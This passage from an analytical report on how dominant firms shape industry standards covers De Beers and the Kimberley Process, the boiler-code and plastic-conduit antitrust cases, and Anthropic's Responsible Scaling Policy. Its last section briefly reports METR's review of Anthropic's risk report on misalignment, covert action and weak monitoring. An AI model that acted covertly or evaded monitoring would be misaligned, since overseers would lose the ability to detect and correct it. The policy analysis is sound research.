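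De Beers at first insisted that nobody could track stones from mine to shop. In October 1999 it changed course and stopped buying Angolan diamonds anywhere in the world. JCK's *The Fight Over ‘Dirty Diamonds’* pointed out that this went further than United Nations sanctions, which still allowed trade in stones with an Angolan government certificate. De Beers said it had found the certificates unreliable. Five months later it began giving its buyers written guarantees.

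The rest of the industry acted in 2000. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, called a conference of governments, companies and campaigners in Kimberley in May, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. In July, at a trade congress in Antwerp, Canada's ambassador to the UN warned dealers that diamonds could face a boycott like the one that had ruined the fur trade. The industry agreed there to a certification system with sealed bags and independent monitoring. Braid and Castle (2000), in *How a little band of London activists forced the diamond trade*, reported that campaigners were startled by how far and how quickly the industry had moved.

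Nobody had launched a mass boycott, but the threat of one could work without being carried out, as could the threat of a bill in Congress. Many campaigners were reluctant to launch a boycott because it would have hurt poor African countries that mined diamonds legally. But Americans bought half the world's diamond jewellery, and one campaigner said she had to persuade a network of 38,000 churches not to discourage engaged couples from buying rings.

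De Beers had the most to lose from a boycott. Braid and Castle put the global diamond industry at $7 billion a year and De Beers's share at 60 percent, or about $4.2 billion. A 5 percent drop in sales would have cost De Beers $210 million a year, but would have cost a dealer with 2 percent of the market only $7 million. If a tracking system cost $50 million a year, De Beers would have gained by paying for all of it.

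Giving up conflict diamonds probably cost De Beers little. The company estimated that they made up 3.7 percent of the world diamond trade by value, though Global Witness had once put the share at almost 20 percent. Some analysts thought that a shrinking African supply would even help De Beers sell its own $4 billion stockpile. The company had also just decided to stop buying the world's surplus diamonds, so it needed another way to stand out, and it could do so by guaranteeing that its stones were conflict-free. Jeremy Pinn, a South African jeweller who bought only from De Beers, told Espelund that the new certificates were "a good selling point too".

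### From a company's guarantee to a government certificate

De Beers could not protect itself from other dealers' conduct by guaranteeing its own diamonds, because shoppers who had heard about blood diamonds might avoid all diamonds. Its public affairs manager, Andrew Bone, argued that an agreement had to bind the whole industry to be effective. Governments, companies and campaigners began negotiating the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme in 2000 to try to achieve this, and it took effect in 2003. Under the scheme, governments certify each shipment of rough diamonds, and exporters seal the stones in tamper-resistant containers. About 40 governments had joined by late 2002.

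The scheme also gave jewellers less reason to pay extra for a De Beers guarantee once every legal shipment carried a certificate. StarKist likewise lost some of its advantage when rivals matched its pledge within hours. In both cases the standard protected sales of the product more than it helped one brand.

Global Witness put De Beers's share of the world market at about 80 percent in 1998, in a statement archived by Global Policy Forum. Press reports in 2000 and 2002 put it at about 60 percent. These figures may not measure the same thing, and certification probably did not cause any decline. A company that stops buying other producers' surplus will sell a smaller share of the world's diamonds whether or not the diamonds are certified.

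De Beers later lost much of its value too. In July 2026 its main owner, the mining group Anglo American, was in talks to sell it for about $1 billion, down from a value of $12.75 billion in 2011 (Ncube, *De Beers Set to Sell for US$1 Billion*, 2026). Reuters' *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer* (2026) links the sale to falling diamond prices and the growing popularity of synthetic stones. The Kimberley scheme gave De Beers no protection against these, because it was aimed at diamonds mined by rebel armies. Years of publicity about blood diamonds may even have helped the makers of synthetic stones.

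### A definition too narrow to change

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough stones that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Violence by a government's own forces does not count, so stones from a mine where soldiers attack diggers can still receive a certificate. This definition suits any company that mines with a government's permission, as De Beers did.

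An article summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Diamonds and blood* went further, alleging that De Beers had manipulated the scheme in its own interest. Supporting this claim would require evidence of what De Beers asked for in the negotiations and what other participants wanted instead. The article's other complaints are easier to believe. It said that large American jewellery retailers were not taking the basic steps they had promised, and that the World Diamond Council, the industry's coordinating body, had not adequately checked on them. Responsible Care in the chemical industry had the same weakness before it required outside certification.

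By 2026 the industry wanted a broader definition of conflict diamonds. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked members in New Delhi on 30 November for "a decision on two words", but the meeting ended on 4 December without one. An African producers' group had proposed new wording in 2025, but that year's meeting also ended without agreement, and campaigners said the vetoes came from all sides. The main dispute is whether the definition should cover abuses by governments, which have to agree to the change. Apple could bypass the CA/Browser Forum after losing a vote because it controlled Safari, but nobody in the diamond trade has comparable power over the Kimberley Process.

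The scheme's effect on wars is uncertain. Bone said the industry's action and UN sanctions had helped weaken Unita, but he spoke for De Beers. By the time the scheme began, Sierra Leone was at peace and Angola had a ceasefire. Yearsley admitted "we missed the boat" in those countries, though he thought the scheme would be useful if fighting resumed.

### The boiler code and Hydrolevel

A firm can gain from a standard without persuading anyone to change it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body with more than 90,000 members, publishes a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, because the boiler could otherwise explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades.

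McDonnell & Miller used a float that fell with the water, while a newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a fixed probe. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so the probe could briefly lose contact even when there was enough water. Hydrolevel therefore added a short delay before its device cut off the fuel. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

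The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what followed. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He met the chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they drafted a letter asking whether a device with a delay complied with the code, in words they thought would bring a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it to ASME, whose staff passed it to Hardin for a reply.

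Hardin treated his answer as "unofficial", so the rest of the subcommittee never saw it before it went out. He wrote that a delay gave no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. An appeals court later noted that this reasoning was flawed, because a probe placed high enough could allow for the delay and still cut the fuel in time. But the reply was on ASME's letterhead and signed by a staff member, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

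Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME confirmed that the code did not prohibit delays. The correction, which ended with a warning paragraph James had suggested, came too late to restore the firm's reputation. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated, missed James's part in the original letter, and commended him for being forthright. His role came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold for salvage everything it owned except the lawsuit.

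ASME, the only defendant that did not settle, argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor benefited from it. The Supreme Court held it liable by six votes to three because its officials had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably think they spoke for the society. The majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. The dissenters thought the ruling would encourage plaintiffs to sue non-profit bodies instead of the companies that had gained from the misconduct. The majority replied that most plaintiffs would rather face a rich corporation in front of a jury.

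A memo quoted in the judgment suggests that the letter was part of a longer effort. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because he was skilled at getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products, a strategy the executive credited for its market share of more than 70 percent. The executive had reason to exaggerate James's value, but the memo provides internal evidence of motive, which most accounts of champion firms lack.

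### Packing the vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. For years builders had mostly run electrical wiring through steel pipes, called conduit. Indian Head made a conduit from PVC, a plastic, and around 1980 asked the association to allow it in the code.

Allied Tube, a large steel conduit maker, and other steel companies paid for people to join the association and vote against the plastic conduit proposal at its annual meeting. According to the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied recruited 155 of these members and the steel side had 230 votes in total. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted.

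Judge Lumbard recorded in the appeals court's opinion that a jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law would triple. The jury also found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had partly believed that plastic conduit was unsafe. It held Allied liable for subverting a process meant to reach a consensus.

Allied's main defence was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which allows American companies to lobby the government for a law that hurts their competitors without breaking antitrust law. Allied argued that influencing the electrical code was equivalent to lobbying because governments routinely adopted the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the doctrine does not protect an economically interested firm that conspires to influence a private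 standards body, if the harm to competition results directly from the private action.

### What the two rulings mean for firms that write standards together

Neither court barred competitors from writing safety standards together. But firms have less legal protection when they work in a private committee than when they lobby a legislature. DuPont could safely ask governments for a treaty that would hurt its competitors. If the same companies had met privately and agreed which chemicals to keep off the market, they would have had to show that the agreement helped competition more than it harmed it.

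A standards body also has to control what people do in its name. ASME could have barred James from working on questions about his employer's competitors and required several members to review each reply. It introduced new procedures in response to the lawsuit. Limits on how many new members can vote, or on how many votes one industry can hold, would have made Allied's plan harder to carry out. Such rules slow a committee down, but they protect an honest champion, whose competitors will otherwise suspect that its technical arguments are commercially motivated.

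Interpreting a standard needs as much care as writing it. McDonnell & Miller gained an advantage from the boiler code without changing its wording, because the firm's people had the job of answering questions about it. A vaguer code would have given them even more to decide.

Juries in these cases also did not have to decide whether the rejected product was safe. A champion can sincerely believe that a competitor's design is dangerous, as Allied partly did, and still break the law by the way it keeps that design out of a code.

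### Do regulations help some firms against others?

Court records show that firms sometimes use safety rules to harm competitors, but not how often rules help one group of firms at another's expense. In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985; journal version 1987) tried to measure this for rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency.

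Like Salop and Scheffman, they argued that a firm can gain from a rule that costs its competitors more. They expected rules to favour large firms and unionised ones, which often had safer workplaces already, as well as the older industrial states of the North and Midwest, the "Frostbelt". The EPA set tighter standards for new plants and for plants in areas with clean air than for old plants in dirty areas, and this put many factories in the South and West at a disadvantage.

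Bartel and Thomas compared around 120 manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They measured regulation by OSHA fines and spending on pollution control, then estimated how its effect on profits and wages changed with three features of the industry. In simplified form:

effect of regulation = *a* + *b* × plant size + *c* × union share + *d* × Frostbelt share

They expected *a* to be negative, because rules cost money, and the other three numbers to be positive. The results matched, although the benefit of size faded in larger plants. The table gives their estimates for profits when one feature changes and the others stay at their averages. A positive number means heavier regulation raised profits.

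| Feature | At zero | At the average | At the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant size | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.56 |
| Share of workers in unions | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Share of workers in the Frostbelt | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.08 |

(The paper prints the highest figure for plant size as −0.056, but its own equation gives −0.56.)

Regulation slightly reduced profits in the average industry and raised them in the most unionised or most northern ones. For industries with average union membership and location, the estimates show a loss at every plant size. The wage estimates do show a gain at large plants, and Bartel and Thomas suggest that workers may have captured most of the extra money. They also trust the wage results more, because their data on profits were poor. At least for plant size, their conclusion that regulation had become "a predatory device" is therefore stronger than their evidence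 on profits supports.

A more basic objection is that the study compared industries, not firms. If industries with many unionised plants did better under regulation, union firms may have taken business from non-union ones, but the study did not observe this between competitors. Fines are also an imperfect measure of cost, since a company that complies fully may spend a great deal and pay no fines. Nor did the study examine whether firms that gained from a rule had campaigned for it.

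Pashigian suggests in *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* that regulators may inspect small plants less often and less carefully, which would work the other way. Bartel and Thomas found that OSHA inspected small plants more heavily per worker in the mid-1970s, but the difference had largely disappeared by 1978.

As they use the word, "predation" also requires harm to consumers, and they admitted that they had not weighed the rules' overall benefits against their costs. The evidence that the rules improved safety is modest. An earlier paper, *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (Bartel and Thomas, 1982), estimated that 10 percent more inspections would reduce lost workdays by about 0.4 percent. *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity* (Gray, 1986) found no significant reduction in injuries. OSHA's rules may thus have moved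 money between firms while doing little to protect workers, though they could also have improved safety at workplaces that were never inspected.

### Who gets their design into international standards

A champion that wants its own design adopted has to win in the committee that writes the standard. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and held over 200 interviews about three private bodies that write global rules. The International Accounting Standards Board covers financial reporting, and the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission together produce 85 percent of international product standards.

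*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), the researchers' own summary of their project in The Regulatory Review, reports that conflicts of interest were common, especially between American and European firms, but that governments played little part in them. The winners were those who learned early what a committee was planning and then spoke with a single voice, rather than those with the most economic power. European standards bodies passed on information and settled differences at home, so European firms tended to prevail on product standards. American institutions did this well in finance but badly for products, so American firms tended to prevail on accounting rules.

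These results suggest that a champion should agree a position with its domestic competitors before the international work starts, which may mean giving up part of its own design. But Büthe and Mattli studied groups of firms from the same country, not single champions, and surveys measure only how much influence firms believe they had. A firm that got the wording it wanted may also have gained nothing from it in the market.

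### Scoring the historical cases

The table gives the best available answers for the five champions. A question mark means that the answer rests on thin evidence.

| Champion | Whose design? | Who bore most of the cost? | Did the champion's profits or share rise? | Did the public gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Governments', stricter than DuPont proposed | CFC users and small producers | Probably higher than under a purely American ban (?) | Yes |
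| Visa | Visa's | Merchants | Unknown (?) | Probably (?) |
| Apple and Google | Google's proposal, which Apple imposed | Website operators and certificate issuers | No visible gain (?) | Probably (?) |
| StarKist | StarKist's pledge, then a definition set by Congress | Tuna boat owners | No lead over rivals, but canned tuna gained (?) | Partly |
| De Beers | Governments', on lines the industry had accepted | Dealers who could not prove a stone's origin (?) | May have avoided a boycott, but later lost value (?) | Uncertain (?) |

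The champion's design survived best where the champion controlled access, as Visa and the browser makers did. Where governments wrote the final rule, it differed from the champion's proposal. The cost fell largely on businesses that did not compete with the champion, such as merchants, boat owners and website operators. DuPont's case is the clearest exception, because small CFC makers lost their business.

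Every answer about profit is uncertain because nobody can observe what each champion would have earned without the standard. For Visa and Apple, there are not even before-and-after figures that isolate the standard's effect.

The answers on public benefit vary more in quality. DuPont's is the strongest, since the treaty ended most CFC production. The answer for StarKist is only "partly" because the 1992 fishing agreement probably caused most of the fall in dolphin deaths. The other three are weaker because there is no good measure of how much fraud, impersonation or fighting those standards prevented.

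## How Anthropic's safety policy spread to other AI developers

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. By the end of 2025, eleven other AI developers had published policies of the same type, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them. Meanwhile, Anthropic had decided that it could not keep the strictest part of its own policy, a promise to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

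Policies of this type are called frontier safety frameworks. In them, developers set out which model capabilities will trigger which tests and safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### What a framework contains

A developer can't write detailed rules for dangers that its models don't yet pose. Frameworks therefore consist mostly of promises to add certain protections if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing.

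The "if" is a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the lowest threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses a higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new weapon of this kind.

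The developer tests a model at intervals during training and before release to find out whether it is near a threshold. The tests include expert questions, long tasks the model must complete by itself, and trials that compare people working with and without its help.

The "then" part is a set of safeguards. Some make a released model harder to misuse, such as programs called classifiers that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025.

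A framework also needs a rule for cases where a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The developer can promise to hold back the release, to stop training, or only to reconsider its plans. The frameworks differ most on this rule, which is also the most burdensome for developers.

### From a company policy to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
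| 27 October 2023 | Leading developers publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in a test version |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
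| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four companies that joined later and twelve that had published a framework. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

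The other eight faced no penalty. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Inflection AI from the United States. The format had therefore spread much more widely among American companies than elsewhere. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

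SB 53 applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its heaviest duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

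None of this makes companies meet a common safety level. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The EU code goes further, since its signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria for that judgement.

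The penalties also differ greatly. A violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million, while the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million.

### Whether Anthropic caused the spread

Looking back on its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) listed a "race to the top" among its original aims, in which competitors would feel pressure to improve their safeguards and similar policies would become industry standards or inform laws. It concluded that this part had worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight.

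In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, recalls that when recruits joined because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". In the two-firm market, this is a gain in *s*, with skilled staff in place of customers. Skilled staff are scarce enough for the effect to be real, but Amodei gives no example of a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice only to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much the practice matters.

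METR has a competing claim to the idea. Then called ARC Evals, it published its own general description of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic's policy appeared in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits METR with introducing the concept. ARC Evals had tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2023, so both companies could have got the idea from it. OpenAI announced in late October 2023, only five weeks after Anthropic published, that it was writing a similar policy. It may have started before Anthropic published, much as Bumble Bee already had a plan when StarKist made its dolphin-safe pledge.

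Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government also pushed leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas. One was "responsible capability scaling", an idea officials had evidently picked up from Anthropic or ARC Evals. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all replied, but most of the replies described existing practices rather than thresholds.

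The publication dates of the later frameworks are the best evidence that governments, and not only Anthropic's example, led developers to adopt them. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. Anthropic's policy had been public for 17 months by then, and if its example had been enough, these five companies would probably have published at different times over that period.

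Pending laws probably also encouraged developers to adopt safety frameworks. SB 1047, a California bill introduced in early 2024, would have required written safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it that September. The EU adopted its AI Act the same year. A developer that expected such a rule would lose little by writing a framework in advance.

Anthropic therefore probably deserves credit for showing that a company could publish such a policy and still compete, and for leading OpenAI to publish its own sooner. It deserves much less credit for the nine frameworks that followed Seoul, which owe more to a government deadline. But governments might have asked for something vaguer without a working example to copy, and a company with a published policy could tell legislators that compliance was feasible. DuPont's pledge on CFCs had a similar effect.

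### What rivals copied and what they left out

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Catastrophic misuse, autonomous replication | Weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| New tests when effective compute grows | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times | No fixed multiple |
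| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | Pause, or add other protections | No release at "high" risk, stop development at "critical" |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer scales up a model's effective compute 100-fold, a rule of testing at every doubling requires six rounds of tests along the way, while Anthropic's rule requires three and Google DeepMind's two.

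Rivals copied the structure almost completely. METR compared the frameworks and found that they share capability thresholds, protection of model weights, limits on deployment, conditions for halting, and a plan to test models thoroughly enough to bring out their full abilities. Each company chose its own numbers and list of risks. Meta's framework left out the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes, which was central to Anthropic's.

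Companies also did not commit to outside enforcement. The three policies that METR first compared stated intentions to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but did not require the companies to accept an outsider's verdict.

OpenAI's first framework was at least as strict as Anthropic's about when to stop development. In April 2025, OpenAI revised it to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had already warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted them too. Ten months after OpenAI's change, Anthropic made a similar one. Influence in this industry has run in both directions, and a champion firm can also follow its rivals in loosening commitments.

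### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 announcement explained that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as PC Gamer quoted it. Anthropic revised the policy several times before it gave up that requirement:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six |
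| March 2025 | It dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| May 2025 | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| February 2026 | It replaced the pause with conditional commitments, and added regular risk reports |
| July 2026 | It narrowed the threshold for automated AI research |

Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. But the company made the May 2025 change in the same month it first applied ASL-3, so it eased the standard just before it had to meet it.

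Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic writes in the current version that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will delay development only in certain situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
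|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every rival with such a model can strongly argue that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

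The table has no row for a careless close rival, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The company promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. One careless rival is enough to release it from the second commitment. If there were four close rivals and each independently had a 70 percent chance of being able to show strong safeguards, there would be only a 24 percent chance that all four could.

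The reasoning is the same as in the two-firm market. A developer that pauses alone falls behind less careful ones, which then set the pace, and Anthropic believes this could leave the world less safe. Anthropic also said that tests had proved more ambiguous than it expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. The federal government had also become less interested in safety rules. Some protections may be impossible for a single company to provide. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

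Critics saw the change as a broken promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an insider defending the change, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding the company to a mast. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, but it accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was more binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI, identifies the old commitment to pause as a central difference between the two versions.

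The defence understates the critics' complaint. Companies normally keep the right to revise their policies, but recruits and outsiders relied on this promise because they thought Anthropic would keep it when doing so became difficult. The company says it had never faced the situation it feared, which means it withdrew the promise before it was tested. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found manageable. The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, whatever other companies did.

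However, Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is good, and it applies to every burdensome voluntary standard. A firm that accepts this argument should want a law that binds everyone, and Anthropic has continued to ask for one.

The legal effect of the change is probably small. SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. Anthropic meets these legal duties mainly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

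### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise of more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine it. The company has also invited outside reviews before the policy required them, which gives the system a check that Responsible Care lacked for its first decade.

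The first of these reports, from February, argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. It said the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its defences were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

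Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

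This agreement is worrying because limited ability is the one protection that disappears as models improve. The review was also fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing.

METR had much greater access for two studies it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but said Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did make redactions this time, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish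 its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic's. Members of the toxicity programme for CFC substitutes also kept data from the public, but here an independent body has seen the data.

### Reaching the threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and not on anything the company had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

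The threshold is met when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Because progress multiplies, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace. Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. It said it wanted to detect a loop of accelerating improvement but had found this difficult to define.

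On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and said no incident had prompted it.

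The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will still hold back a model without a binding promise, which is a real sacrifice in a field that moves this fast. But the company decides when the delay ends. Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days itself, which gives a fair idea of how much less a champion will do alone than it wants everyone to do.

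The announcement did not win over all the company's critics in the safety movement. Shortly beforehand, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Investors seemed untroubled, and the company's shares rose about 7 percent.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear about where AI was heading. Sacks also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

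Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no interest in harming them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed in September, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. Anthropic had said it would prefer a federal standard but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted.

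Anthropic has the stronger case on SB 53. Suppose complying with the law costs $3 million a year. That is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold, and far less for OpenAI or Google, which had already published frameworks. A rule this cheap can't raise rivals' costs much, and the start-ups that Sacks was worried about don't have to comply. Anthropic did gain something, because the law requires every company it covers to adopt a practice Anthropic had already paid for, but OpenAI and Google gained in the same way and neither endorsed the bill.

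The charge fits Anthropic's more ambitious proposals better. Anthropic recommends that at higher thresholds every developer be able to argue strongly that stolen weights would not enable a catastrophe. A company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could hardly satisfy such a rule. Meta and several Chinese developers have released models this way, while Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers and sells access to them. If the recommendation became law, it could remove a category of cheaper competitors. It might also be right, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. As with the steel companies that opposed plastic conduit, sincere concern and commercial advantage can favor the same rule.

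In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had been accused of regulatory capture for advocating regulation. The evidence since then is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. He found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A single national rule would have spared every large developer from complying with several state ones.

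A month later Amodei took nearly the opposite position. He argued that any federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or the leaked text may have been an opening offer to legislators who wanted to override the states. A company seeking protection from regulation would not normally ask to remain subject to stricter state laws and lawsuits.

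## The 2026 plan for a joint AI standards body

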